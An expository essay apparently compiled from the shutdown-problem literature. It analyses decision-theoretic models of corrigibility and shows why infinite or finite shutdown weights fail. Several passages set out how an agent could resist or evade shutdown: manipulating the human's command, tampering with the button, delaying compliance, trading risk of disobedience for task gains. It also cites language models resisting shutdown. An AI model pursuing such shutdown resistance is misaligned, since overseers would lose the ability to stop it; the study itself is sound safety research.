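# Why an infinite weight on shutdown makes an agent useless

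## The shutdown problem as a decision model

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that is useful while it runs and that people can turn off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) states three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, it doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. In this literature, an agent is any system that picks among options according to how it ranks their results, and the button stands for whatever channel humans use to order a stop.

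Without the third requirement the problem is trivial, since a machine that never does anything won't resist being shut down. But a system with a goal can usually achieve more of that goal while it is running, so a system capable enough to work this out has a reason to interfere with being shut down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that simple programs are easy to stop with a button, but that it is harder to stop an agent that can consider disabling the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building a second agent that has no button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews experiments in which some language models resisted shutdown.

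One remedy is for the designer to add a fixed amount of utility whenever the agent obeys the current shutdown command. This amount is the shutdown weight, γ (gamma). If γ is large enough, no amount of good work makes up for disobeying. But even an infinite γ doesn't solve the problem, because of how such an agent compares its options.

### Acts, lotteries and expected utility

Decision theory describes a choice using states, outcomes and acts. A state is one way the unknown facts might turn out, an outcome is what the chooser ends up with, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use the example of a shop assistant whose customer wants a refund for a defective product. The assistant can refund at once, refuse, or ask the customer to send the product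 back for a check, which costs 2 euros in shipping. The best act depends on whether the product is defective and whether the customer is telling the truth, and the assistant knows neither.

Once the chooser attaches a probability to each state, an act becomes a lottery: a list of outcomes with the chance of each. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those chances:

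v(x) = Σ p(w) · u(x(w)), summed over all states w,

where p(w) is the probability of state w and u(x(w)) is the utility of what act x yields there.

Suppose an agent has three available tasks, with utilities of 0 (perhaps sitting idle), 4 and 10. These task utilities cover only the ordinary work, not the shutdown command. A lottery with even chances of the 10-task and the 0-task has an expected utility of 5, so the agent chooses it over a guaranteed 4-task.

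John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences obey four axioms, then there is some assignment of numbers to outcomes under which the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Two of the axioms, completeness and transitivity, matter less for infinite weights than the other two. Completeness requires that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally, which rules out preference gaps. Transitivity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.

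Continuity, also known as the Archimedean axiom, requires that if option B is worse than A but better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. With the three tasks, a 90% chance of the 10-task and otherwise the 0-task is worth 9, which is better than the 4-task, while a 10% chance is worth 1, which is worse. The axiom excludes any outcome so good or bad that no change in the odds can compensate for it.

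The independence axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. The 10-task is better than the 4-task, so a coin flip between the 10-task and the 0-task must be better than a coin flip between the 4-task and the 0-task. The first coin flip is worth 5 and the second is worth 2.

Together, the axioms give meaning to the distances between the numbers, not just their order. If the middle task is worth 4, the agent is indifferent between doing it for certain and taking a gamble with a 40% chance of the 10-task and a 60% chance of the 0-task. An outcome of infinite weight can't be traded off against ordinary tasks in this way.

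### Putting the command into the act

Benavoli and colleagues turn the shutdown problem into a choice of this kind by adding a component to each act. An act becomes a pair [a, x], where a is the agent's shutdown state and x is the ordinary work. The agent shuts down if a = 1 and stays on if a = 0. The human's command, a\*, is 1 for "shut down" and 0 for "stay on". The agent complies when a = a\*.

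In the pair [1, x], x is easiest to read as the condition in which the agent leaves its work when it shuts down, since a machine that is off does no work.

The agent has three moves:

- DoN ("do nothing"): carry out [a\*, o], the status quo, where o is the work already in place.
- BLOCK: carry out [0, x], staying on with some task x.
- CAUSE: carry out [1, y], shutting down with some task y.

The last two names fit only half the time. If the human has said "stay on", an agent that plays BLOCK is simply getting on with task x, and nobody would object. BLOCK is disobedience only when a\* = 1, and CAUSE only when a\* = 0. (The full model has a fourth move, deferring the choice to the human, which Benavoli and colleagues set aside for the first part of their analysis.)

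They then lay down three desiderata:

- D1: when a\* = 1, the agent never plays BLOCK, because a compliant move always beats it.
- D2: when a\* = 0, the agent never plays CAUSE, for the same reason.
- D3: preferences over tasks do not depend on the shutdown state, and preferences over the shutdown state do not depend on the task.

D3 is called mutual preferential independence. The idea is that a shutdown command works like an emergency stop, whose importance doesn't depend on what the machine is doing. This commits the model to giving the same credit or penalty for shutdown whether the agent stops in the middle of operating on a patient or in the middle of sorting files. Any difference between the two has to show up in x.

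### Why the shutdown term must follow the command

Under D3 the utility of an act splits into a sum:

utility of [a, x] = s(a) + v(x),

where s(a) is whatever the shutdown state contributes and v(x) is the task utility. Benavoli and colleagues take this result from the fourth chapter of Peter Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970), and they leave the exact statement of the independence condition to that book.

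The exact statement of D3 matters once lotteries are involved. Suppose the 10-task added 10 units while the agent was on but only 7 when it shut down, with the other tasks shrinking in proportion. The agent would rank the tasks the same way in both cases, which is what D3 seems to require, but its utility would not be additive. An agent with an additive utility must also be indifferent between two coin flips. The first yields either "on, with the 10-task" or "off, with the 0-task". The second yields either "on, with the 0-task" or "off, with the 10-task". Both give even chances of on and off, and of the 10-task and the 0-task, so they differ only in which task is paired with which state.

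Now let s(a) be a fixed function that does not depend on the command. When a\* = 1, D1 requires shutting down with the 4-task to rank above staying on with the 4-task. The task is the same on both sides, so it cancels, and s(1) must be larger than s(0). When a\* = 0, D2 requires s(0) to be larger than s(1), so no fixed function can satisfy both D1 and D2.

This is the core of what Benavoli and colleagues prove as their Proposition 6: given D3, the agent can satisfy D1 and D2 for all tasks only if the shutdown term depends on a\*. The conclusion is close to common sense. Someone who says "shut down" prefers the machine off, and someone who says "stay on" prefers it on, so a utility function meant to capture that person's preferences has to change with what they say. The simplest function that does so pays γ for compliance and nothing for disobedience:

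| | a = 0 (stays on) | a = 1 (shuts down) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a\* = 0 ("stay on") | v(x) + γ | v(x) |
| a\* = 1 ("shut down") | v(x) | v(x) + γ |

Set γ = 12 and fill in the three tasks:

| | a = 0 (stays on) | a = 1 (shuts down) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a\* = 0 ("stay on") | 12, 16, 22 | 0, 4, 10 |
| a\* = 1 ("shut down") | 0, 4, 10 | 12, 16, 22 |

Every compliant act is worth at least 12 and every disobedient one at most 10, so the agent complies whatever the tasks are. Any γ above 10, the gap between the best and worst tasks, would ensure this here. Suppose the human orders a shutdown while the 4-task is in place, and the agent can use BLOCK to stay on with the 10-task or CAUSE to shut down with the 0-task. DoN is worth 16, CAUSE 12 and BLOCK 10, so the agent shuts down and leaves the 4-task in place. If the human says "stay on" instead, DoN is worth 16, CAUSE 0 and BLOCK 22, so the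 agent chooses BLOCK and does the 10-task.

That last choice makes the agent useful. The weight raises the value of every compliant act by the same amount, so within the upper layer 22 is still more than 16, and 16 more than 12. An infinite weight would also have to preserve these differences for the agent to be useful.

Proposition 6 also matters in practice because designers often train a system on records of human choices instead of writing its utility function by hand. Benavoli and colleagues note that if those records leave out the command, the agent learns a fixed shutdown term that follows the majority of cases. Suppose most of the recorded choices favoured staying on, and the agent learned to assign 12 units to being on and none to being off. If ordered to shut down with the 4-task in place, it would value compliance at 4 and staying on with the 10-task at 22. The researchers suggest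 building the layered term in by hand, with γ chosen in advance, and learning only v(x) from data.

### The dispute over difficulty

Researchers disagree about how hard the shutdown problem is. Thornley proved three theorems about agents whose preferences meet a few seemingly harmless conditions. The theorems suggest that such agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even if they must give up something else they value to do so. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of interruptible AI, describes this as a trade-off, because the patience and discrimination that make an agent useful can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button. Thorstad replies that Thornley's first theorem covers only what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops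 it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing may do harm. Proposition 6 requires conditional preferences of this kind. Thorstad mainly objects to using such theorems to argue for existential risk, and he has a point there. His reply is less helpful to a designer, who still has to build the conditional preference into the machine. Even an agent that obeys every request to stop may prefer that the request never comes.

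### Two things the model holds fixed

The model of Benavoli and colleagues can't express that last preference because it treats a\* as a fact that the agent finds and cannot change. BLOCK here means ignoring a command that the human has already given, while Thornley's second requirement was about interfering with whether the human gives the command.

Soares and colleagues put this possibility at the centre. In their model the agent acts first, its action changes the probability that the programmers press the button, and only then does it act again. If the programmers don't press, the agent collects its ordinary utility. If they do, it shuts down and collects a fixed reward c. Suppose the ordinary work is worth 10, the chance of a press is 50%, and the agent can shift that chance to 10% or to 90% by taking some trouble that lowers the value of its work to 9. The expected utilities are then:

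| | c = 2 | c = 10 | c = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button alone | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Make a press less likely | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Make a press more likely | 2.7 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

If the reward for shutdown is low, the agent accepts a loss to keep people from pressing the button, and if it is high, the agent accepts a loss to get them to press it. Soares and colleagues prove that both results hold in general. In the example, the agent doesn't try to influence the button when the reward c equals the 10 units available without a press. Soares and colleagues set the reward the same way in their own model.

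The layered table has the same weakness. If shutting down leaves the work at 0, the best compliant act is worth 22 under "stay on" and 12 under "shut down". An agent able to influence the human would therefore gain 10 units by securing the "stay on" command. Both figures include γ, so raising it by any finite amount leaves this gain unchanged.

The model also assumes that an agent that decides to comply does comply. The shutdown state a is part of the act, so an agent that chooses [1, x] is certain to be off. *Human Control* (2023) contains a model that makes neither simplification. In that model, the agent's first decision influences the human's command, and the agent then makes a second decision on whether to obey. Shutdown is a further event, which counts as having happened only if any subagents have stopped too.

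Benavoli and colleagues grant that uncertainty causes problems for strict rules such as "do not kill", since driving a car always carries some small chance of killing someone. They consider shutdown more tractable because the instruction is relatively clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. For example, a qualified pilot is there to take over when an autopilot is switched off. This is a fair answer to worries about what happens after a shutdown, but it doesn't address the chance that the shutdown fails or that the agent has misheard the command. Once that chance is included, the two layers are no longer separate. At γ = 12, the 4-task with certain compliance is worth 16, while the 10-task with a 90% chance of compliance is worth 10 + 0.9 × 12 = 20.8, so the agent chooses the 10-task despite the risk.

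## How large the weight on shutdown must be

The shutdown weight γ must exceed the most task utility the agent can gain by disobeying, which is 10 for the agent with tasks worth 0, 4 and 10.

Benavoli and colleagues give the general condition:

γ > v(x) − min(v(o), v(y)), for every choice of o, x and y,

where x is the task the agent would do if it ignored the order, o is the work already in place, and y is any other condition in which it could leave its work on shutting down. For the "stay on" command, x and y change places and the threshold stays the same.

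The threshold depends on the difference in the work's value between carrying on and stopping. If stopping never left that value below 4, any γ above 6 would be enough. Designers can therefore lower the threshold by making shutdowns less disruptive to the work.

### One command, many tasks

A single shutdown order can end a whole series of tasks. If it ends k tasks worth up to 10 each, disobeying can yield as much as 10k and complying as little as γ, the weight on shutdown, so γ must exceed 10k. A weight of 12 already fails at k = 2, where the tasks can be worth 20. A weight of 1000 works up to k = 99.

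Benavoli and colleagues mention the case of k = 3, a simplified version of an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2025). Each language model had three tasks and was warned during the first to expect a shutdown when it started the next. Some models got around the shutdown instruction and carried on.

An agent built for general work has no natural limit on k, so no γ fixed in advance is large enough for every k. Benavoli and colleagues therefore consider γ = ∞, but reject it because the agent could then no longer compare one compliant act with another.

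The threshold grows because the agent receives γ once while the task utilities add up. A designer could instead give the agent γ at every step at which its state matches the command. Over k steps, a disobedient agent would then lose kγ and gain at most 10k, so a γ above 10 would be enough for any k. But this works only while the order stays in force. Suppose the agent can use the first step to get the order permanently changed to "stay on". It loses γ once, then receives both γ and the task utility at every later step. Its total is 10k + (k − 1)γ, compared with kγ for shutting down, so γ must again exceed 10k.

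### The price of a small risk

Even with a single task, an agent with a finite weight on shutdown will accept some risk of non-compliance to do a more valuable task. The agent with γ = 12, for example, accepted a 10% risk of non-compliance to do the 10-task instead of the 4-task. An extra probability p of non-compliance lowers the agent's expected utility by pγ, so it accepts the risk whenever the gain in task utility is greater than pγ. In that example the gain was 6 units, so the agent would have accepted any added risk below 50%.

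| γ | Added risk of non-compliance that a gain of 10 buys |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | anything below 83% |
| 1,000 | anything below 1% |
| 100,000 | anything below 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | anything below 0.001% |

Small risks also add up. At γ = 1000, an agent will take a 0.9% risk of failing to comply for a gain of 10. If it does so on each of 100 commands, and the risks are independent, it has about a 60% chance of failing to comply at least once.

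Raising γ lowers the risk of disobedience that the agent will accept for a given gain, but no finite γ lowers it to zero. A designer who wants the agent never to accept any such risk, however much work it would get done, therefore has another reason to choose an infinite weight. It is less clear that this aim is sensible, since almost anything an agent does carries some risk of disobedience.

### Putting a limit on task utility

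The argument from many tasks assumes that the total task utility can grow forever. Discounting prevents this. An agent with a discount factor δ multiplies the utility of a task t steps ahead by δ to the power t. If no task is worth more than 10, the total is at most

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ).

With δ = 0.99 the total never exceeds 1000, so any γ above 1000 is enough however many tasks there are.

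| Number of tasks k | γ must exceed, without discounting | γ must exceed, with δ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 29.7 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 634 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | just under 1,000 |

The model behind this table treats shutdown as a single yes-or-no choice, so the agent can't comply late. If it can, even a short series of tasks requires a larger weight. Suppose the agent receives γ when it shuts down, discounted like any other reward, and earns nothing from work from then on. Stopping now is worth γ, while doing a task worth 10 first and stopping one step later is worth 10 + 0.99γ. The agent stops at once only if 0.01γ is greater than 10, so γ must again exceed 1000. The threshold is the same for a delay of any length. Without discounting, no finite weight prevents delay, because 10 + γ is always more than γ.

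So an infinite weight isn't necessary for choices with known results, as long as task utility has a limit. A more patient agent needs a larger weight, because the total rises to 10,000 at δ = 0.999 and to 100,000 at δ = 0.9999. The designer also has to know the scale of v(x), which is awkward if the agent learns v(x) from human choices between tasks. Utilities of 0, 4 and 10 describe the same preferences between tasks as utilities of 0, 400 and 1000, but a γ of 12 works only with the smaller numbers. The designer can clip the learned utilities so that anything above 10 counts as 10, but then the agent can't tell a task worth 15 from one worth 10.

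A limit on task utility also does much less to stop the agent from risking disobedience than to stop it from choosing certain disobedience. With γ = 1001, the agent prefers certain compliance to certain disobedience even if 1000 units of work are at stake. But for those 1000 units, it would accept any risk of disobedience below 99.9%. To keep the acceptable risk below 1%, γ would have to be at least 100,000.

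### A finite penalty that ensures obedience

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt represent the weight on shutdown as a penalty K in a two-decision model. The agent receives this penalty if the human orders a shutdown that doesn't happen. Carey and Everitt prove that, under certain conditions, some finite K is enough to make the best policy obedient.

The proof is simplest for what the literature calls a causally indifferent agent. It plans both for "stay on" and for "shut down" but ignores its own influence on which command arrives. Its score is the expected task utility under "stay on", minus K times the probability q that it fails to shut down under "shut down". Let η be the size of the largest expected task utility. A disobedient policy scores at most η − Kq. An obedient one pays no penalty, so it scores at least −η even if its work goes as badly as possible. Obedience therefore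 wins whenever

K > 2η / q.

With η = 10, K must exceed 20 for a policy that always disobeys, and 2000 for one that disobeys 1% of the time. If task utilities can't fall below 0, these thresholds halve to 10 and 1000.

The penalty has to meet this condition for every disobedient policy, so the smallest possible q determines how large K must be. A smallest q exists in their model because every variable has finitely many values, so there are only finitely many deterministic policies. An agent that can adjust its risk continuously may have no smallest q. Suppose it can choose any risk p of non-compliance, perhaps by shortening a safety check, and gains 10√p in task utility. At γ = 1000, its best choice is a risk of 0.0025%, which gains 0.05 in task utility and incurs a penalty of 0.025. A larger γ lowers the chosen risk, but never to zero.

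Three other conditions must hold. Some policy must be able to obey a shutdown order. Once K is large enough, the agent's best policy must keep the human "vigilant", meaning that the human asks for a shutdown whenever stopping looks better than going on. That policy must also be "cautious", meaning that shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

Carey and Everitt prove a similar result for utility indifference, in which the agent receives compensation, like the reward c in the model of Soares and colleagues, that makes it neither seek nor avoid the shutdown order. This result needs stronger conditions, such as that the agent's first decision must always leave it able to obey, because the agent makes that decision as if no shutdown order could come. The guarantee is also weaker because it covers only orders that the human might give under the agent's policy.

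A large K can't replace these conditions. *Human Control* gives an example in which the agent can manipulate the human, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown despite wanting one. Agents of both designs choose to manipulate. The utility-indifferent agent obeys every order it receives, but the human's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 for an immediate shutdown. Raising K makes no difference, because the agent incurs no penalty if the human never gives the order.

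### Five utilities with fixed weights

A single shutdown weight gives the agent no reason to tell the truth or to keep the off switch working. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) adds separate utilities for goals like these and works out how large their weights must be. The paper uses a one-round game in which an AI assistant can act at once (which disables the off switch), wait for the human's approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or turns it off. Neither side sees the full situation, and the assistant can send the human a message.

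The assistant's total utility is α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the weights are positive and each is smaller than the one before. Nayebi calls the five utilities "heads". The last column of this table lists one set of weights that satisfies the conditions below.

| Utility | What it measures | Range | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | −1 or +1 | 100 |
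| U₂, switch access | minus the change in the probability that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | 70 |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if everything the assistant says is true, otherwise −1 | −1 or +1 | 60 |
| U₄, caution | minus the average change in a set of side measures, such as whether the power supply is intact | −1 to 0 | 50 |
| U₅, task | ordinary usefulness | −B to B | 1 |

B is the limit on task utility, and the example takes B = 10. The conditions also involve a number c, the mildest penalty that U₄ can impose apart from no penalty at all. With c = −0.5, the three weight gaps are:

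- W1: α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, or 100 > 60 + 25 + 10 = 95.
- W2: α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅, or 60 > 25 + 10 = 35.
- W3: α₄ > (2B / |c|)α₅, or 50 > 40.

Each condition comes from comparing the worst result of behaving well with the best result of behaving badly. An assistant that waits scores at least 100 − 60 − 50 − 10 = −20, even if it lies, causes the greatest possible side effects and does its task as badly as possible. One that doesn't wait scores at most −100 + 60 + 10 = −30, so waiting always scores at least 10 more.

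Among assistants that wait, a truthful one scores at least 100 and a lying one at most 50. Among those that wait and tell the truth, one with no side effects scores at least 150 and one with side effects at most 145. This last comparison assumes that an option with no side effects exists. Nayebi concludes that the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and only then maximises task utility.

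The threshold for γ follows the same logic. Changing U₁ from −1 to +1 adds 200 units, so deference here acts as a shutdown weight of 200, and the limit B keeps the task from outweighing it.

This utility is a finite weighted sum, although Nayebi calls it lexicographic. A true lexicographic order would compare U₁ first and consider the other utilities only if there was a tie. With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in a lower utility can make up for a small enough loss in a higher one. If the off switch becomes 10% less likely to work, U₂ falls by 0.1 and the total falls by 7, so a task gain of 10 more than makes up for it. This trade never arises in the one-round game, because waiting always leaves the switch intact. If everything else is equal, a task gain of 10 also outweighs any added chance below 5% of failing to defer.

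### Learned utilities and repeated rounds

In practice, the assistant would have to learn these utilities from data, and it would make mistakes. Nayebi proves a bound for this case. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the margins by which good behaviour wins in the three comparisons, which are 10, 50 and 5 in the example. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned total, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the assistant's policy falls short of the best one. The probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or causes side effects is then at most

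(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

The sum of the three fractions is 0.32. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 1.6%. If ε_model is 1, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. ε_model can easily reach 1, because α₁ is 100 and an error of 0.01 in U₁ alone is enough.

A larger weight on deference doesn't solve this, because it magnifies the error in U₁ along with the margin. As α₁ grows, the bound on the chance of failing to wait levels off at about twice the error in U₁. The bounds on lying and on side effects get worse without limit, since their margins stay the same while the total error grows. So an infinite weight on a learned measure of obedience would make this guarantee worthless. (Very large finite weights can also cause rounding errors in a computer.)

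The abstract of Nayebi's paper describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history. This is much stronger, because a system can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in rare cases, and a shutdown order may well be one.

Nayebi extends the result to T rounds, with the assistant maximising the discounted sum of its utility in each round. Any subagents it creates must inherit the same five utilities. The difficulty is that one act can change everything that follows, as with the agent that gets its order changed. The proof allows for the worst case by requiring each margin to exceed

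2M · δ / (1 − δ),

where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is the largest possible size of one round's utility. With the example's weights, M is 290. At δ = 0.99 the margins would have to exceed 57,420, and the largest of them is 50.

Larger weights don't close this gap at such a discount factor, because they also increase M. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist if δ is below 1/2 and, when c = −1, below 1/3. Even these limits seem too high. Each of the first three weights is larger than α₄, so M is more than 4α₄ and the required margin is more than 8α₄δ / (1 − δ). The margin for caution is less than α₄, so δ must be below 1/9. At δ = 1/9, the agent values a task worth 10 two steps ahead at about 0.12.

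For larger δ, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards, without giving details. Clipping every round to the same range doesn't help. If each round's utility lies between −M and M, good behaviour can score at most 2M more than bad behaviour in one round, but the required margin is at least 2M once δ reaches 1/2. To help, clipping would have to reduce later rewards more than present ones. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a patient agent will obey. Such an agent might still obey, since the proof assumes that every later round turns out as badly as possible.

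A low discount factor also weakens the bound. The bound on the total probability of failure includes the factor 1 + 1/δ + 1/δ² + …, with one term for each round, because a failure in a late round barely lowers the agent's discounted total. Over ten rounds this factor is about 10.5 at δ = 0.99 and 29,524 at δ = 1/3. If the agent learns and plans without error, the probability of failure is still zero. Otherwise, the errors must shrink very quickly as the number of rounds grows to keep the bound small.

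## Adding an infinite weight to options with known results

An infinite shutdown weight requires rules for adding ∞ to real numbers. The usual rules come from the extended real numbers, which consist of the real numbers, +∞ and −∞. In this system, ∞ is larger than every real number, and ∞ + r = ∞ for every real number r.

With γ = ∞, the tasks worth 0, 4 and 10 have these utilities:

| | a = 0 (stays on) | a = 1 (shuts down) |
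| --- | --- | --- |
| a\* = 0 ("stay on") | ∞, ∞, ∞ | 0, 4, 10 |
| a\* = 1 ("shut down") | 0, 4, 10 | ∞, ∞, ∞ |

The agent obeys both commands, since ∞ is more than 10. But when the human says "stay on", all three tasks are worth ∞, so the agent has no reason to do the task worth 10 rather than sit idle. It still ranks the tasks it could do while disobeying, but this doesn't help because it never disobeys.

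The agent's next action depends on how it breaks ties. If it picks a task at random, its work is worth 4.67 on average. If it sticks with whatever is already in place, it may do the task worth 4 forever. It could also do harm, because a task that causes 1000 units of damage is worth ∞ − 1000, which is still ∞. Similarly, an agent told to shut down while carrying a heavy load places equal value on setting the load down and dropping it.

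The agent ranks the options in the same way for every finite γ above 10, and it loses its ranking of the tasks only when γ is infinite.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) calls this property of ∞ "reflexivity under addition". Pascal's Wager is the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the possible reward, salvation, is infinitely good. Pascal wrote that "unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it". On Hájek's reading, this suited Pascal because he thought nothing could be better than salvation. The designer of an agent, by contrast, needs obeying and doing the 10-task to be better than obeying and doing nothing.

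The same property rules out cancelling. In ordinary arithmetic, no number c satisfies c + 4 = c + 10, because subtracting c from both sides would give 4 = 10. But ∞ + 4 does equal ∞ + 10, so the extended real numbers leave ∞ − ∞ undefined to avoid the contradiction.

### Are the options incomparable?

Benavoli and colleagues write that with γ = ∞ "the model would be useless", because ∞ + v(x₁) and ∞ + v(x₂) are "incomparable". "Useless" is fair, but "incomparable" is misleading because it could mean that the options tie, that their difference is undefined, or that there is a preference gap between them.

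Any two extended real numbers are either equal or one is larger. Since ∞ equals ∞, the options tie. The basic choice rule of Benavoli and colleagues keeps every option that no other option beats, so it keeps all three tasks, and the agent is indifferent between them.

The comparison fails altogether if the agent has to subtract one utility from the other. Benavoli and colleagues use a rule of this kind to model people who sometimes choose the worse of two similar options. The probability of choosing z over y is

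Φ((v(z) − v(y)) / (√2 · σ)),

where σ measures the noise in the person's judgement and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. If σ = 3, someone choosing between the 10-task and the 4-task picks the better one about 92% of the time. Adding a finite γ to both utilities doesn't change this, because 22 − 16 is also 6. At γ = ∞ the difference is ∞ − ∞, so the formula gives no probability at all. It still works for the choice between obeying and disobeying, where the difference is ∞ − 10 = ∞ and the probability of obeying is 1.

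In a preference gap, neither option is preferred, but the two aren't equally good either. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the example of someone who might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but who prefers mint with chips to plain mint. If pistachio and plain mint were equally good to this person, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

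This gives a test for telling a gap from a tie. Take two options A and B, neither of which the agent prefers, and improve A slightly:

| Relation between A and B | Is improved A better than A? | Is improved A better than B? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tie at a finite utility | Yes | Yes |
| Preference gap | Yes | No |
| Tie at ∞ | No | No |

The last column may explain why "incomparable" seems to fit. No finite improvement can break a tie at ∞, just as a small improvement can't close a preference gap. But an agent with a preference gap between translating and filing would still rather translate well than badly, while an agent with an infinite weight on shutdown is indifferent between translating well and translating badly.

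The infinite weight removes even the preference for options that are certain to be better in every respect. Suppose one plan yields 10 units of work at each of 100 steps and another yields 4 at each. The first plan is better at every step, but with γ = ∞ both plans are worth ∞, so the agent has no preference between them.

Benavoli and colleagues' definitions earlier in their paper also count against calling this a gap. They reserve "proper" incomparability for a chooser with several conflicting utilities, and the agent here has only one. Their basic choice rule also satisfies negative transitivity, which means that if the agent prefers x to y, then for any third option z it prefers x to z or z to y. The ice cream preferences violate this condition because the person prefers mint with chips to plain mint but ranks neither of them against pistachio. The agent with γ = ∞ satisfies it because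 it prefers every compliant option to every disobedient one and treats all compliant options as equal.

### Preference gaps by design

Thornley proposes to solve the shutdown problem by giving agents preference gaps between certain trajectories, where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. His agents satisfy "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). They have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, meaning that shutdown comes after the same number of steps, but no preferences between trajectories of different lengths.

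Suppose an agent can run for one day or two, and its total work can be worth 0, 4 or 10 in either case. A POST agent may prefer work worth 10 to work worth 4 when both options last the same number of days. But it has no preference between one day worth 4 and two days worth 10, or between one day worth 10 and two days worth 4. Raising the value of the two-day work to 1000 would not give it a preference, and neither would any other improvement or worsening. The ice cream case is different, because Thornley would prefer pistachio if someone put raisins in the mint.

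An agent with an infinite weight on shutdown ranks obedience above disobedience but can't choose among the tasks it may do. This is almost the reverse of a POST agent, which can choose among tasks whenever the time of shutdown is the same and lacks preferences only about when it shuts down.

The blog post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why indifference can't make an agent both useful and safe. Let A1 and A2 be outcomes in which nobody presses the shutdown button, with A2 the better one, and let B be an outcome in which someone does. A useful agent spends resources to get A2 instead of A1. A safe agent doesn't spend resources to change whether the button is pressed. If the agent were indifferent between B and each of the other two outcomes, and its preferences were transitive, it would also be indifferent between A1 and A2. But a useful agent prefers A2, so its preferences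 must have a gap, meaning a pair of outcomes where it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

An agent with γ = ∞ avoids the contradiction by giving up the preference for A2. It values obeying "stay on" with the 10-task exactly as much as obeying "shut down" with the work left at 0. With any finite γ it would gain 10 units by securing the "stay on" command, but at γ = ∞ this incentive disappears. But the agent has no reason to leave the button alone either. Tampering takes time and effort, but subtracting them from ∞ still leaves ∞. A POST agent does take them into account, because they make its trajectories worse than others of the same length.

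In Thornley's framework, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. Lacking a preference in this sense covers ties as well as gaps, so an agent that breaks infinite ties at random also lacks preferences. To produce POST, he proposes training agents in repeated episodes and reducing their reward when they keep choosing trajectories of the same length. The agents can't observe or remember the lengths they chose before, so they have to choose at random instead of alternating. He reports that this method worked well on simple agents.

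One objection to relying on gaps, raised in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, is that an agent can manipulate the button without changing the overall chance of a press. Suppose A1, A2 and B would occur with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. The agent could turn some A1 cases into B by causing a press, and turn the same number of B cases into A2 by preventing one. If it shifts 10 percentage points each way, B stays at 40%, while A1 falls to 20% and A2 rises to 40%. The agent gets more of what it prefers, but the human loses some control over when the agent shuts down.

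Thornley replies to the post that resisting shutdown uses resources, so he would also train agents not to accept a loss at one trajectory length just to make another length more likely. For instance, an agent might earn 1 unit at the first step if it leaves the button alone and nothing if it blocks the button, plus 2 units at the second step if it is still running. Leaving the button alone is then better by 1 unit whether the agent runs for one step or two, and filling in preferences between different lengths doesn't reverse that.

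This reply works if resistance brings no gain at any length, but resistance does bring a gain in the example with A1 and A2. If A1 is worth 4 and A2 is worth 10, the average value of the work when nobody presses the button rises from 7 to 8. An agent that ignores the probabilities of different lengths could still find the manipulation worthwhile if it used up less than 1 unit of value.

### Rewarding obedience or penalising disobedience

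The designer can write the shutdown weight as a reward for obeying or as a penalty for disobeying. With a finite weight, both give the same ranking:

| | Agent obeys | Agent disobeys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward of 12 for obeying | 12, 16, 22 | 0, 4, 10 |
| Penalty of 12 for disobeying | 0, 4, 10 | −12, −8, −2 |
| Infinite reward for obeying | ∞, ∞, ∞ | 0, 4, 10 |
| Infinite penalty for disobeying | 0, 4, 10 | −∞, −∞, −∞ |

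Subtracting 12 from every number in the first row gives the second. An agent that picks the option with the highest utility makes the same choice in both rows, because subtracting a constant doesn't change which number is largest. Turning the third row into the fourth would require subtracting ∞ from every number, but ∞ − ∞ is undefined.

With an infinite penalty, the agent obeys and does the 10-task. The absorption of finite differences hasn't gone away, since −∞ + 10 is still −∞. It now affects only the disobedient options, which the agent avoids anyway. So when results are known, the failure that Benavoli and colleagues describe comes from writing the weight as a reward. (An infinite penalty causes other trouble once every option carries some probability of non-compliance.)

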